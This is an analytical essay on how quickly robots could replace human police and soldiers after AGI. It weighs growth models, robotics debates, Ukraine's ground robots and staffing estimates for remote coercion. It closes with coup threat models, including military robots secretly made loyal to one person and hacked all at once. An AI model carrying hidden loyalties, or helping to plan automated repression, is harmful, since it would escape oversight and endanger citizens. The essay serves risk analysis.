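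Energy output cannot double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvests all it can. With realistic delays and saving, doubling takes four to five years. The second doubling is much faster. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With plants running around the clock, the stock of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

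In a simpler version of the model, Binder assumes that investors build a separate robot economy that reinvests all of its output. If they invest 13% of national income each year, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve, because most of the growth comes from the machines' own output. In 2023, 0.1% of American national income was about $28 billion. A million robots at Binder's price of $30,000 each would cost $30 billion. If capable robots existed at that price and suppliers could make the parts, a large state could pay for a robot police force out of its ordinary budget, without an industrial explosion.

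Binder measures the lag from full automation, when robots can already do the work. He admits that investors may take time to redirect their money and that early automated building projects may run late. But by then the economy may already have shifted towards automation and machinery, which would shorten the transition.

### Slow adoption, missing tasks and scarce resources

Some of Binder's answers to the usual objections work better for an economy than for coercion. Although new technologies often need decades to spread, he thinks slow adoption could only postpone an industrial explosion. He calls a few years of adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for the calendar date, but three years of slow adoption could stretch a five-year lag to eight. Binder also expects AI workers to spread quickly because a firm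 can take them on like skilled staff, though he says this is truest of software. A firm that wants robots has to buy them, install them and rearrange its plant around them.

He gives a similar answer on regulation. If one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if the United States refuses them, China will gain a far larger industrial base. This rivalry would put pressure on governments that might prefer to wait. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If they are right to worry, the fastest build-out might happen in countries whose rulers have the most use for obedient machines.

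Economists tend to object instead that some tasks will resist automation and hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti model growth with such "weak links": every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Binder replies that workers displaced by machines can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers, and by then someone will probably have automated the remaining task. The arithmetic is right if people can switch tasks, but it is less convincing where the remaining task takes years to learn, as maintaining a chip plant does.

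The timing of robotic coercion also depends on which task robots still can't do. If they can do everything except subdue people who resist, then on Binder's reasoning the economy can grow twentyfold while the lag continues. A ruler would have vast numbers of machines but still need human police.

Limited resources are a weaker objection. Binder finds that even steep rises in the cost of mining slow growth only a little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper would be the most difficult common metal to supply. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and an economy ten times the size of today's would need roughly three times as much mining capital for each tonne, though aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would then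 make the doubling time closer to two years than one. These limits would not stop a ruler from building a million robots. At 80 kg each, the robots would weigh 80,000 tonnes, less than a thousandth of the weight of the cars made worldwide each year.

Chips might be a harder limit. In the discussion of Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could build extra capacity to make up for slow deliveries. But he conceded that he had not looked into it in detail and that one of his larger sectors might hide the problem. Another reader asked who would buy all this output, given that nobody wants a new car every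 other day. The reply was that states can have arms races, which have no upper limit on spending. A government arming itself against its own people would create the same kind of demand.

### Whether the estimates are too slow

Some readers objected that Davidson and Hadshar had underrated superintelligence. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to set a ceiling on how fast machines could multiply, but evolution did not optimise for the shortest doubling times, and a superintelligence might well do better. Other readers questioned whether there would be a stage of large robots at all. If a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology in one laboratory in a few days, or breed useful organisms that grow as fast as insects, it would have little reason to wait for humanoids.

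Binder's own later work partly supports the complaint. In Part 3 he considers only technology that exists or once existed, and drops only the practices that make sense when labour is expensive. Automated firms need no offices or driver's cabs. They can use cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of a fast-growing economy for nearly all of that time. They can also return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel, which makes it the better choice when robots do the work. Binder estimates that these changes together cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An engineer who commented on Part 3 had earlier estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a machine shop that makes everything at a fifth of normal size, since many industrial processes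 run faster at smaller scales.

Biology shows only that fast replication is possible. Fruit flies cannot lift much and, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, cannot be programmed to build a factory. Growth models cannot predict how soon a superintelligence could design something that replicates as fast as an insect and is as useful as a robot, because that depends on research.

They do show that better machines would help less than one might expect while building still takes time. In a simplified model from Part 3, each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes *T* years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

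*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*)

With no delay, capital that makes twice its own value each year doubles in 4.2 months, and doubling its productivity cuts that to 2.1 months. With a half-year delay, the same improvement cuts the doubling time only from 7.3 months to 4.9. To go much faster, a superintelligence would have to shorten the delays. Binder assumes that AGI would eliminate the time spent on permits and have robot crews build day and night, but concrete would still need time to set, and a new chip plant would still need months of adjustment before most of its chips worked.

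## The case for a long lag: why physical work resists speed

Binder, like Davidson and Hadshar, starts counting when robots can already do the work of making more robots. People who expect a long lag think much of the delay comes before that point, when engineers are still trying to turn promising prototypes into machines worth producing. They also expect slower growth after that point, because people will still have to do part of the work.

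### From a prototype to a useful machine

In his debate with Cotra, Lee's most telling example is a very simple delivery robot. Six years earlier, he had gone to George Mason University to see Starship's robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, and Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but he suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that margins were thin.

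A humanoid robot is much harder to get right. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot is not worth buying, however good its software. Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both doubt that today's robotic hands are good enough, and Brooks stresses how much human dexterity depends on touch. Lee thinks that steel and plastic may never match a hand that heals itself, and that a substitute might take decades to develop.

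Cotra thinks poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies do, as she thinks they did with self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so if she is right, AGI could make existing bodies useful quite soon. She is less sure about hands, and wants to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, good hands may be missing only because nobody has yet found it profitable to make them.

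Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs. That would help a factory owner much more than a police chief, whose robots have to handle people. Lee also says that if the world needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, AI could make do with robots that broke down weekly and keep repairing or replacing them. A ruler would need far more than a thousand, but he could tolerate breakdowns better than a firm could, because he could pay for repairs that would bankrupt a delivery company.

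Cotra asked whether a clear trend of robot production doubling every year would be enough to extrapolate from once robots matched the human body. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but he thinks progress on repairs is much harder to forecast. He compares it to Waymo's self-driving software, which handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

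Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a full prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots is slow for an economy, but a police force could be ready sooner because it needs far fewer robots. If the stock starts at a thousand good robots and grows at a constant rate to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, it passes 900,000, enough for the robot police force in the earlier example, after 6 to 12 years. If it grows to a billion in the same time, it passes 900,000 after 5 to 10 years. A ruler who could buy the early output would wait about half as long as Lee's figures suggest. If Lee's doubts about the prototype prove right, though, the ruler would face the full delay in getting one.

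### The last one per cent and unwritten knowledge

Lee does not expect humanoids to take over most jobs soon. For most tasks a simpler robot, bolted to a factory floor, can do 90% of the work more cheaply, and a person can bring it the parts. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job this way and hire people for the rest. The remaining work is scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one step, that person has to be there. An industry that is 99% automated could therefore still depend on many people.

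*When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 blog post from Second Thoughts, makes a similar point about AGI in general. It distinguishes a system that works in a laboratory from a thousand affordable robot workers that a factory can order for Monday morning, and predicts that the second will come years, probably decades, after the first.

Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over the leftover tasks. AI learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained it on a broad range of material, and she expects physical skills to follow the same pattern. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, that would be a sign that she is wrong. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but firms still bought few humanoids,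 he would conclude that people remained essential.

Lee's other argument concerns tacit knowledge, which skilled people use in their work but have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

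Lee wondered how profitable replacing the staff would be, since the plants might not run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee accepted this but suspected that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge might be what is delaying new plants in the United States.

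His thought experiment removes every specialist at once, which is harsher than anything a ruler would face. A government building robots could keep its engineers at work while AI learned from them. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI could survive without people, but a weaker reason to doubt that a government could build its first million robots quickly. It could still cause delay if the robots needed new kinds of parts, because nobody would yet know how to make them.

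### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case for delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision of a person or firm to adopt them, and their diffusion through society. Each stage has its own speed limits. They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it applies to the lag as well as to the date of AGI.

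Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saved little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when firms rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained. Firms had to work out these changes by experiment.

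Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Such caution can be sensible. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a newer tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection.

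Safety requirements also slow learning. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for improving the software. That took more than two decades, because developers had to make each version safe enough before they could put many more cars on the road. Developers teaching a robot to restrain people would face the same problem if they cared about the people it practised on.

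The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest set the pace. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The group also argued that the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data today's AI needs, and that future AI may need far less. It pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. This is a good reply about learning, although teenagers also bring years of practice at seeing and moving. It does less to show how a government would know that a robot had learned enough.

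The AI Futures Project concedes that robots and refitted factories face more barriers than software does, but thinks AI could help overcome them. It cites $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies as a sign of military interest. Narayanan and Kapoor would not count contracts as diffusion. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they insist on judging diffusion by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

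Since then they have taken automated AI research more seriously. In a footnote to the guide, they had already conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automated the research that improves it. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" something like this happens. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities do. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

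METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace is evidence against the view that AI research will stay slow, but it is little evidence against the claim that organisations adapt slowly to new technology. An AI company can change its own methods in weeks, whereas a police force that switched to robots would have to rethink patrols, training, repairs and command.

### Weak links in the economy

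Some economists reach a similar conclusion from the weak-link model, in which the scarcest essential task limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, no substitution is possible, and at one or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If cognitive work earns a third of GDP and AI does an unlimited amount of it, while physical labour and machinery remain as scarce as before, output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19% (their paper gives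 18%).

That calculation leaves the former office workers idle. The table extends the example to test Binder's answer that they can move to the remaining tasks. It assumes that cognitive work, physical work and machinery each earn a third of GDP, and that the freed workers double the physical workforce and do the work as well as the people already in it. The figures are multiples of present output.

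| Elasticity | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers do physical work | The stock of machines doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

Binder is right that moving workers helps: at an elasticity of 0.3, it raises the gain from 19% to 48%. But this happens only once, and then the economy is again short of machinery and physical labour. Fast growth can continue only if robots add to the physical workforce and can do nearly all of the tasks. If machines could do 95% of tasks without limit and the workers on the remaining 5% got no help, output would rise about 3.6-fold. Binder's twentyfold rise requires the workers from the other 95% to move into those last tasks and do them well.

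Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks and firms can move workers and machines to wherever they are most productive. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Firms can move workers in both cases, so the difference comes from how quickly machines improve and take over the remaining tasks.

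Critics therefore attack the assumption that this will be gradual. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces the disagreement with Jones to different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Digital workers would do little to relieve a shortage of physical workers, but directed research matters a great deal for coercion, because if making arrests were the one thing robots could not do, a frightened government would spend heavily on solving that problem.

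Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from his work, while accepting that AI itself will improve very rapidly. Jones adds that weak links may bring some dangers forward, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. Holding down a population, by contrast, requires patrols, arrests, transport and prisons all to work. But it takes far fewer machines than transforming an economy, so it need not wait for fast growth.

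### Delays a ruler could override

A ruler with emergency powers could remove some of these delays by suspending safety rules and liability, buying robots that no firm would find profitable, and ordering people to do the tasks that machines cannot. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor note that slow diffusion does not protect against everyone, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. They also warn that emergency declarations and executive orders bypass the normal processes that keep governments accountable. Their warning is about restrictions on AI companies, but a government could use the same powers to put untested robots on the streets.

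A ruler is only partly like an attacker, however, because he needs a large organisation to run his machines. The history of electricity suggests that organisations can be slow to adopt a technology even when nothing forbids it. Factory owners were free to rebuild their plants and stood to profit from it, but they took decades to learn how. A ruler could order a police force to use robots tomorrow, but its officers and engineers would have to learn to use them well by trial and error. AI might shorten this process by planning the changes and learning from every unit at once. Tolerance for injuries would shorten it further, since robots could then practise on the public.

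Government orders would do least to shorten the earliest delays. An order can't make a motor last longer or give a robot hand a better sense of touch, although money can pay for more attempts. A government can make its own specialists train an AI, but few governments have authority over the engineers in Taiwan. AGI would remove most of this early delay if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains, and a determined ruler could then override much of the remaining delay. If Lee is right about bodies and repairs, the ruler would have to wait like everyone else.

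The last one per cent of the work to be automated would be a smaller obstacle for a ruler than for an economy. In a police force of 300,000, machines that did 95% of the work would leave enough for 15,000 people, and at 99% they would leave enough for 3,000. Those people could still refuse orders, and they would have to be wherever the robots got stuck, but a ruler can choose 3,000 people for their loyalty far more easily than 300,000.

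## The case that today's drones and remote systems are enough

A ruler with a few thousand loyal people for the hardest jobs may not need very capable machines for the rest. Some people therefore think robotic coercion does not require AGI or general-purpose robots. A state could give each part of police work to a machine that already does it, such as a camera, a drone or a gun on tracks. It could cover the gaps with remote systems, which a human operator steers or supervises from a distance. If this view is right, the timing of robotic coercion depends much less on AI progress than most forecasters assume.

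A force with operators still has human enforcers, so strictly it would not end the lag. But a small enough force would spare the ruler most of the danger that enforcers pose. Whether he could rely on so few people depends on which tasks the machines can do and how many people it takes to run them.

### Which police tasks machines can do

| Task | What machines can do in 2026 | What still takes a person |
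|---|---|---|
| Watching | Fixed cameras and drones cover streets and squares; wheeled and humanoid robots patrol the gaps | Repairs |
| Identifying | Software matches faces and number plates to records | Checking doubtful matches |
| Warning | Drones, loudspeaker posts and traffic robots give orders | Following up when people ignore them |
| Dispersing | Drones drop tear gas and fixed turrets fire it | Reloading, and keeping the crowd from coming back |
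| Arresting | Drones and armed ground robots can make someone surrender and walk | Seizing, searching and handcuffing anyone who will not |
| Searching buildings | Four-legged robots climb stairs and open simple doors; small drones fly from room to room | Forcing locks, moving furniture, removing whoever is inside |
| Guarding prisoners | Locks, cameras and alarms keep people in cells | Feeding, treating and moving them, searching cells, stopping fights |
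| Killing | Drones and ground robots shoot people or blow them up | Usually steering the machine and choosing the target |

Machines are good at watching people and killing them. They are worst at the tasks in between, which require handling a person who resists.

In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, robots do some of the work of watching and warning road users. The local company SUPCON Information has had 15 traffic robots on duty since May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Each is 1.88 metres tall, moves on wheels, and uses cameras and radar to spot e-bike riders without helmets, cars over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red. The robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., moving between preset positions without remote control. They carry no guns and have no power to arrest anyone.

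SUPCON counts more than 170,000 warnings by August, or about a hundred per robot per day. It also credits the robots with helping to cut helmetless riding and stop-line offences by more than 40%, a figure that Reuters could not verify. Human police may deserve part of the credit, because a rider who puts on his helmet after a robot's warning may well be thinking of the officers who back it up. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a rush hour in which a robot worked one side of a crossing while the deputy head of the local traffic squadron directed the other. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) explains that when a robot spots an offence, it sends a record to a police centre, where a person decides what to do.

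At the 2026 Hangzhou Marathon in November, a humanoid robot patrolled preset routes, covering spots that fixed cameras missed. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) lists its tasks as monitoring junctions, patrolling, giving warnings and answering questions. The event tested whether the robot could move through a crowd, but the 36,000 runners had no reason to fight it, so its ability to control a crowd went untested.

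Identifying a ruler's opponents is harder than spotting bare heads. Suppose the police want to find 10,000 organisers in a city of 10 million, using software that correctly classifies 95% of organisers and 95% of everyone else. It would flag 9,500 organisers, along with about 500,000 other people. Better software would shorten the list, but someone would still have to question, follow or arrest the people on it.

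Police have already used machines to disperse crowds. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. In 2022, the Israeli army mounted remote-controlled turrets above the Al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Such weapons can clear a road for an hour, but in Haryana barricades and lines of police kept the farmers from marching on.

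A robot can spare police a dangerous search even if it cannot hold the suspect, as a case from Massachusetts shows. In March 2024, state police sent a four-legged robot into a house where a man had barricaded himself with a rifle. It searched the upper floors, then found him in the basement, where he knocked it over and shot it. Officers then used tear gas and arrested him.

Killing him would have been easier, because a far simpler robot than the one in Massachusetts can do it. In Dallas in 2016, a gunman shot five police officers dead, and police ended the standoff that followed by steering a bomb-disposal robot up to him and setting off an explosive charge, which killed him.

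### What Ukraine's robots have done

The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence on how uncrewed machines perform against people who fight back. Ukraine's ground robots, mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles, carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Many carry supplies or wounded soldiers, but some fight. In *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, Noone (2026) describes how operators used three drones and two ground robots, without any Ukrainian infantry, to kill a five-man Russian squad hiding in a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region.

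In the summer of 2025, a single robot with a machine gun defended a crossroads for 45 days. Its operator sat about ten kilometres away and fired once drones overhead had confirmed a target, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The Ukrainian army calls this its first fully robotic defence of a position. However, the robot drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

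Ukrainian robots have also taken prisoners, though soldiers completed the capture. In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout with ground robots carrying explosives. As the next robot approached, two survivors threw out a cardboard sign to say they wanted to surrender. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* describes how a drone then led them down the road to waiting Ukrainian infantry. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) quotes the brigade's account that soldiers formally took the men prisoner once they reached Ukrainian lines.

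The two men walked because they would otherwise have been blown up. A ruler prepared to kill anyone who disobeys could use the same threat on his own citizens, and would then need hands only to search people and lock them up. The threat is much less useful to a government that wants its prisoners alive, or that would lose support by killing a student who sits down in the road. Surrenders to robots have also been rare so far. In September 2026 the deputy commander of NC13, a Ukrainian unit that specialises in ground robots, counted at least two, possibly the same two men.

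That count comes from *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. According to the report, the robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* finds that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and urban buildings and to hold ground. When a robot gets stuck in mud or its battery dies, soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under drone attack to fetch it, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the loss will matter little because Ukraine is building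 so many robots that the next 28 might get through.

Policing a capital would be easier than this in some ways. It has paved streets, places to charge batteries and a phone network that the government controls, and demonstrators rarely have attack drones. Buildings are the main difficulty. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, steered a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan. He recalls in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that his team's missions failed most often because the robot lost contact, especially behind buildings and in ditches. Humanoid robots are not yet a practical solution. Ukraine's army considers them heavy, expensive and likely to fall over, and a British researcher whom Noone interviewed thinks four-legged machines are much more likely to reach the front.

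Ukraine has turned to machines partly because it is short of soldiers, and some of that shortage comes from people refusing to serve. In January its defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation (cited in Livingstone 2026, *'We don't have infantry'*). In some sectors, at most twelve fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front, with drones, ground robots, sensors and mines doing much of what infantry used to do. So a state can keep fighting with machines when many of its people will not fight. But the soldiers who remain mostly want to stop an invader, and it is less clear that a ruler whose own people had turned against him could find enough people willing to operate the machines.

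### How many people the machines need

Remote operation protects the operator more reliably than it saves labour. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that operating robots remotely does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that the operator survives when a robot is destroyed. One pilot can generally fly only one first-person-view drone at a time, steering it through its camera. Ground robots need even closer attention, because their navigation software cannot handle mud, holes and rubble, and their operators must also keep in touch with the pilots of the drones above. Rivero once spent nearly forty minutes moving his robot down a shallow ravine, stopping every few metres to switch between four cameras, none of which clearly showed the ground in front of its tracks.

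Better software lets one person run more machines. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a Ukrainian unit in which one pilot runs a raid by five bomber drones. James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA found one person could control 110 drones 97% of the time, and that China has announced a ratio of one to 200. These ratios are probably far too high for police work, because deciding what to do about a man who has locked himself in a flat is a different job from directing a swarm.

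An example shows how much the ratio matters. Take the country of 100 million people and 300,000 police officers again. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so the force fills 60,000 posts. Suppose that 5% of the posts still need someone present, to make arrests and search buildings, which takes 15,000 officers. A machine fills each of the other 57,000 posts and does as much as the officer it replaces, which is generous. For every machine at work, another is charging or under repair, and the fleet needs one support worker for every ten machines. If each operator runs *r* machines at a time, then

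people needed = (5 × 57,000) / *r* + (2 × 57,000) / 10 + 15,000

| Machines per operator | Operators | Support staff | Officers present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285,000 | 11,400 | 15,000 | 311,400 |
| 5 | 57,000 | 11,400 | 15,000 | 83,400 |
| 110 | 2,600 | 11,400 | 15,000 | 29,000 |
| 200 | 1,400 | 11,400 | 15,000 | 27,800 |

With one machine per operator, the ruler needs slightly more people than before. With five, he needs a little over a quarter as many. Beyond about a hundred, the ratio hardly matters, because nearly all the remaining staff repair machines or arrest people. The figure of one support worker for every ten machines is a guess. Rivero reports that Ukrainian brigades put a workshop of ten to twelve people in each battalion of uncrewed systems, but the number of machines per workshop would vary widely. If every five machines needed a support worker, the total at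 one operator to 110 machines would rise to about 40,000.

All these people can refuse orders, but remote operation makes refusal less dangerous to the ruler. His operators are in no physical danger, and the crowd cannot plead with them or win them over. A supervisor can give a reluctant operator's machines to someone else, whereas the Volynsky regiment's soldiers kept their rifles when they mutinied.

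But a smaller force gives each member more power. With one operator for every 110 machines, about 520 operators would be on duty at any moment, and if 50 of them walked out together, about a tenth of the machines would stop until replacements took over. An operator who changed sides might bring 110 machines with him. Technicians would have power too, because robots that nobody repairs soon become useless. If Singh is right that soldiers act on what they expect other soldiers to do, putting the operators in a few control rooms could make a mutiny spread faster.

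A ruler could avoid much of this by letting the machines choose their own targets. Some may already do so. According to *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, Ukraine reportedly used Hornet drones in June to strike supply routes around Mariupol without human intervention. Ukraine is more cautious near civilians. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that it would be very dangerous to let ground robots decide whom to kill where children and old people still live. A ruler who cared less about killing bystanders could let today's software make more of these decisions. Defense One reports that Russia's Lancet drones, which match camera images to stored maps as they close in on a target, work well enough partly because Russian forces worry less about hitting the wrong thing.

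### Killing is easier than governing

Even a force that kills very efficiently may fail to govern. Lacey expects AI to run the opening battles of future wars but thinks armies will still need soldiers on the ground. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who argued that bombing can wipe a country clean of life but holding it takes troops. Opponents choose where to strike. They can cut a railway in one province and burn a tax office in another, so the government has to guard almost everything at once. It also needs people to run the trains, pay taxes and tell the police who set the fire. Few will do so willingly for a government they think has no right to rule.

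The number of people needed to fight an insurgency strengthens this objection. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommends at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, nearly seven times the density of the police force in the example. A country of 100 million people would need 2 million. On the same assumptions as before, with one operator for every 110 machines, the government would still need about 190,000 people, including 100,000 to make arrests and search buildings, which is too many to choose for personal loyalty. Remote systems might therefore let a ruler shrink his police when the country is quiet, but during a revolt, when he can trust his forces least, he might still depend on a large number of people.

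Defenders of this view reply that a ruler at home may not need to fight an insurgency. He already has files on his citizens, officials who come to work and some supporters. His main task is to stop opponents from organising. If cameras and phone records identify the people who call a demonstration, and drones kill a few of them, most others may stay at home. This kind of terror doesn't require dense patrols or much consent. It would work even better for a government that got its revenue from mines or automated factories, because such a government would need fewer willing workers and taxpayers.

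This reply is plausible where the population is frightened and divided, as in many dictatorships. It is weaker once large numbers of people are already in the streets. Terror works only if people believe that obeying will keep them safe, and drones that kill based on poor information destroy that belief. Mines and power lines are easy to sabotage when the people living around them are hostile, and a government that drove out or killed all those people would be committing mass murder rather than making them obey. Drones also cannot do the work that the junta in Ghana needed from its people.

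The strongest evidence for this view would be a government that lost most of its police in an uprising, then used remote systems to regain control of its cities and keep it for months. The war in Ukraine cannot provide this evidence, because robots there are used to fight soldiers at the front, not to govern people. A smaller trial would also help. A police force could patrol one district with machines and measure how many operators, technicians and recovery crews it needs, and how often it still has to send officers. A simpler sign would be a machine that can take an unwilling person out of a building and put him in a cell, alive, with no one else present.

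## The case that power could be seized before robots matter

Robots that can detain people by force may be years away, but someone who wants to take over a government may not need them. Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200, and their leaders had only other people to rely on. Some writers therefore think that AI threatens governments mainly through its ability to plan, persuade, spy and hack, none of which requires factories. If those abilities are enough to seize power, the danger starts when AGI arrives, or even before, rather than after the lag between AGI and capable robots.

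### Coups with and without automated forces

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could have the army's robots built to obey him even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly make them loyal to himself. An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of the robots, or a small group could secretly build a force of its own.

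In the hacking scenario, a government has taken control of AI development, so only the president and a few officials can use the strongest hacking tools. Meanwhile, the army replaces more and more soldiers with robots. AI systems from a single project may have designed most of these robots in a hurry and reused the same software, in which case a few flaws would open most of them to attack. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks many of the robots at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law.

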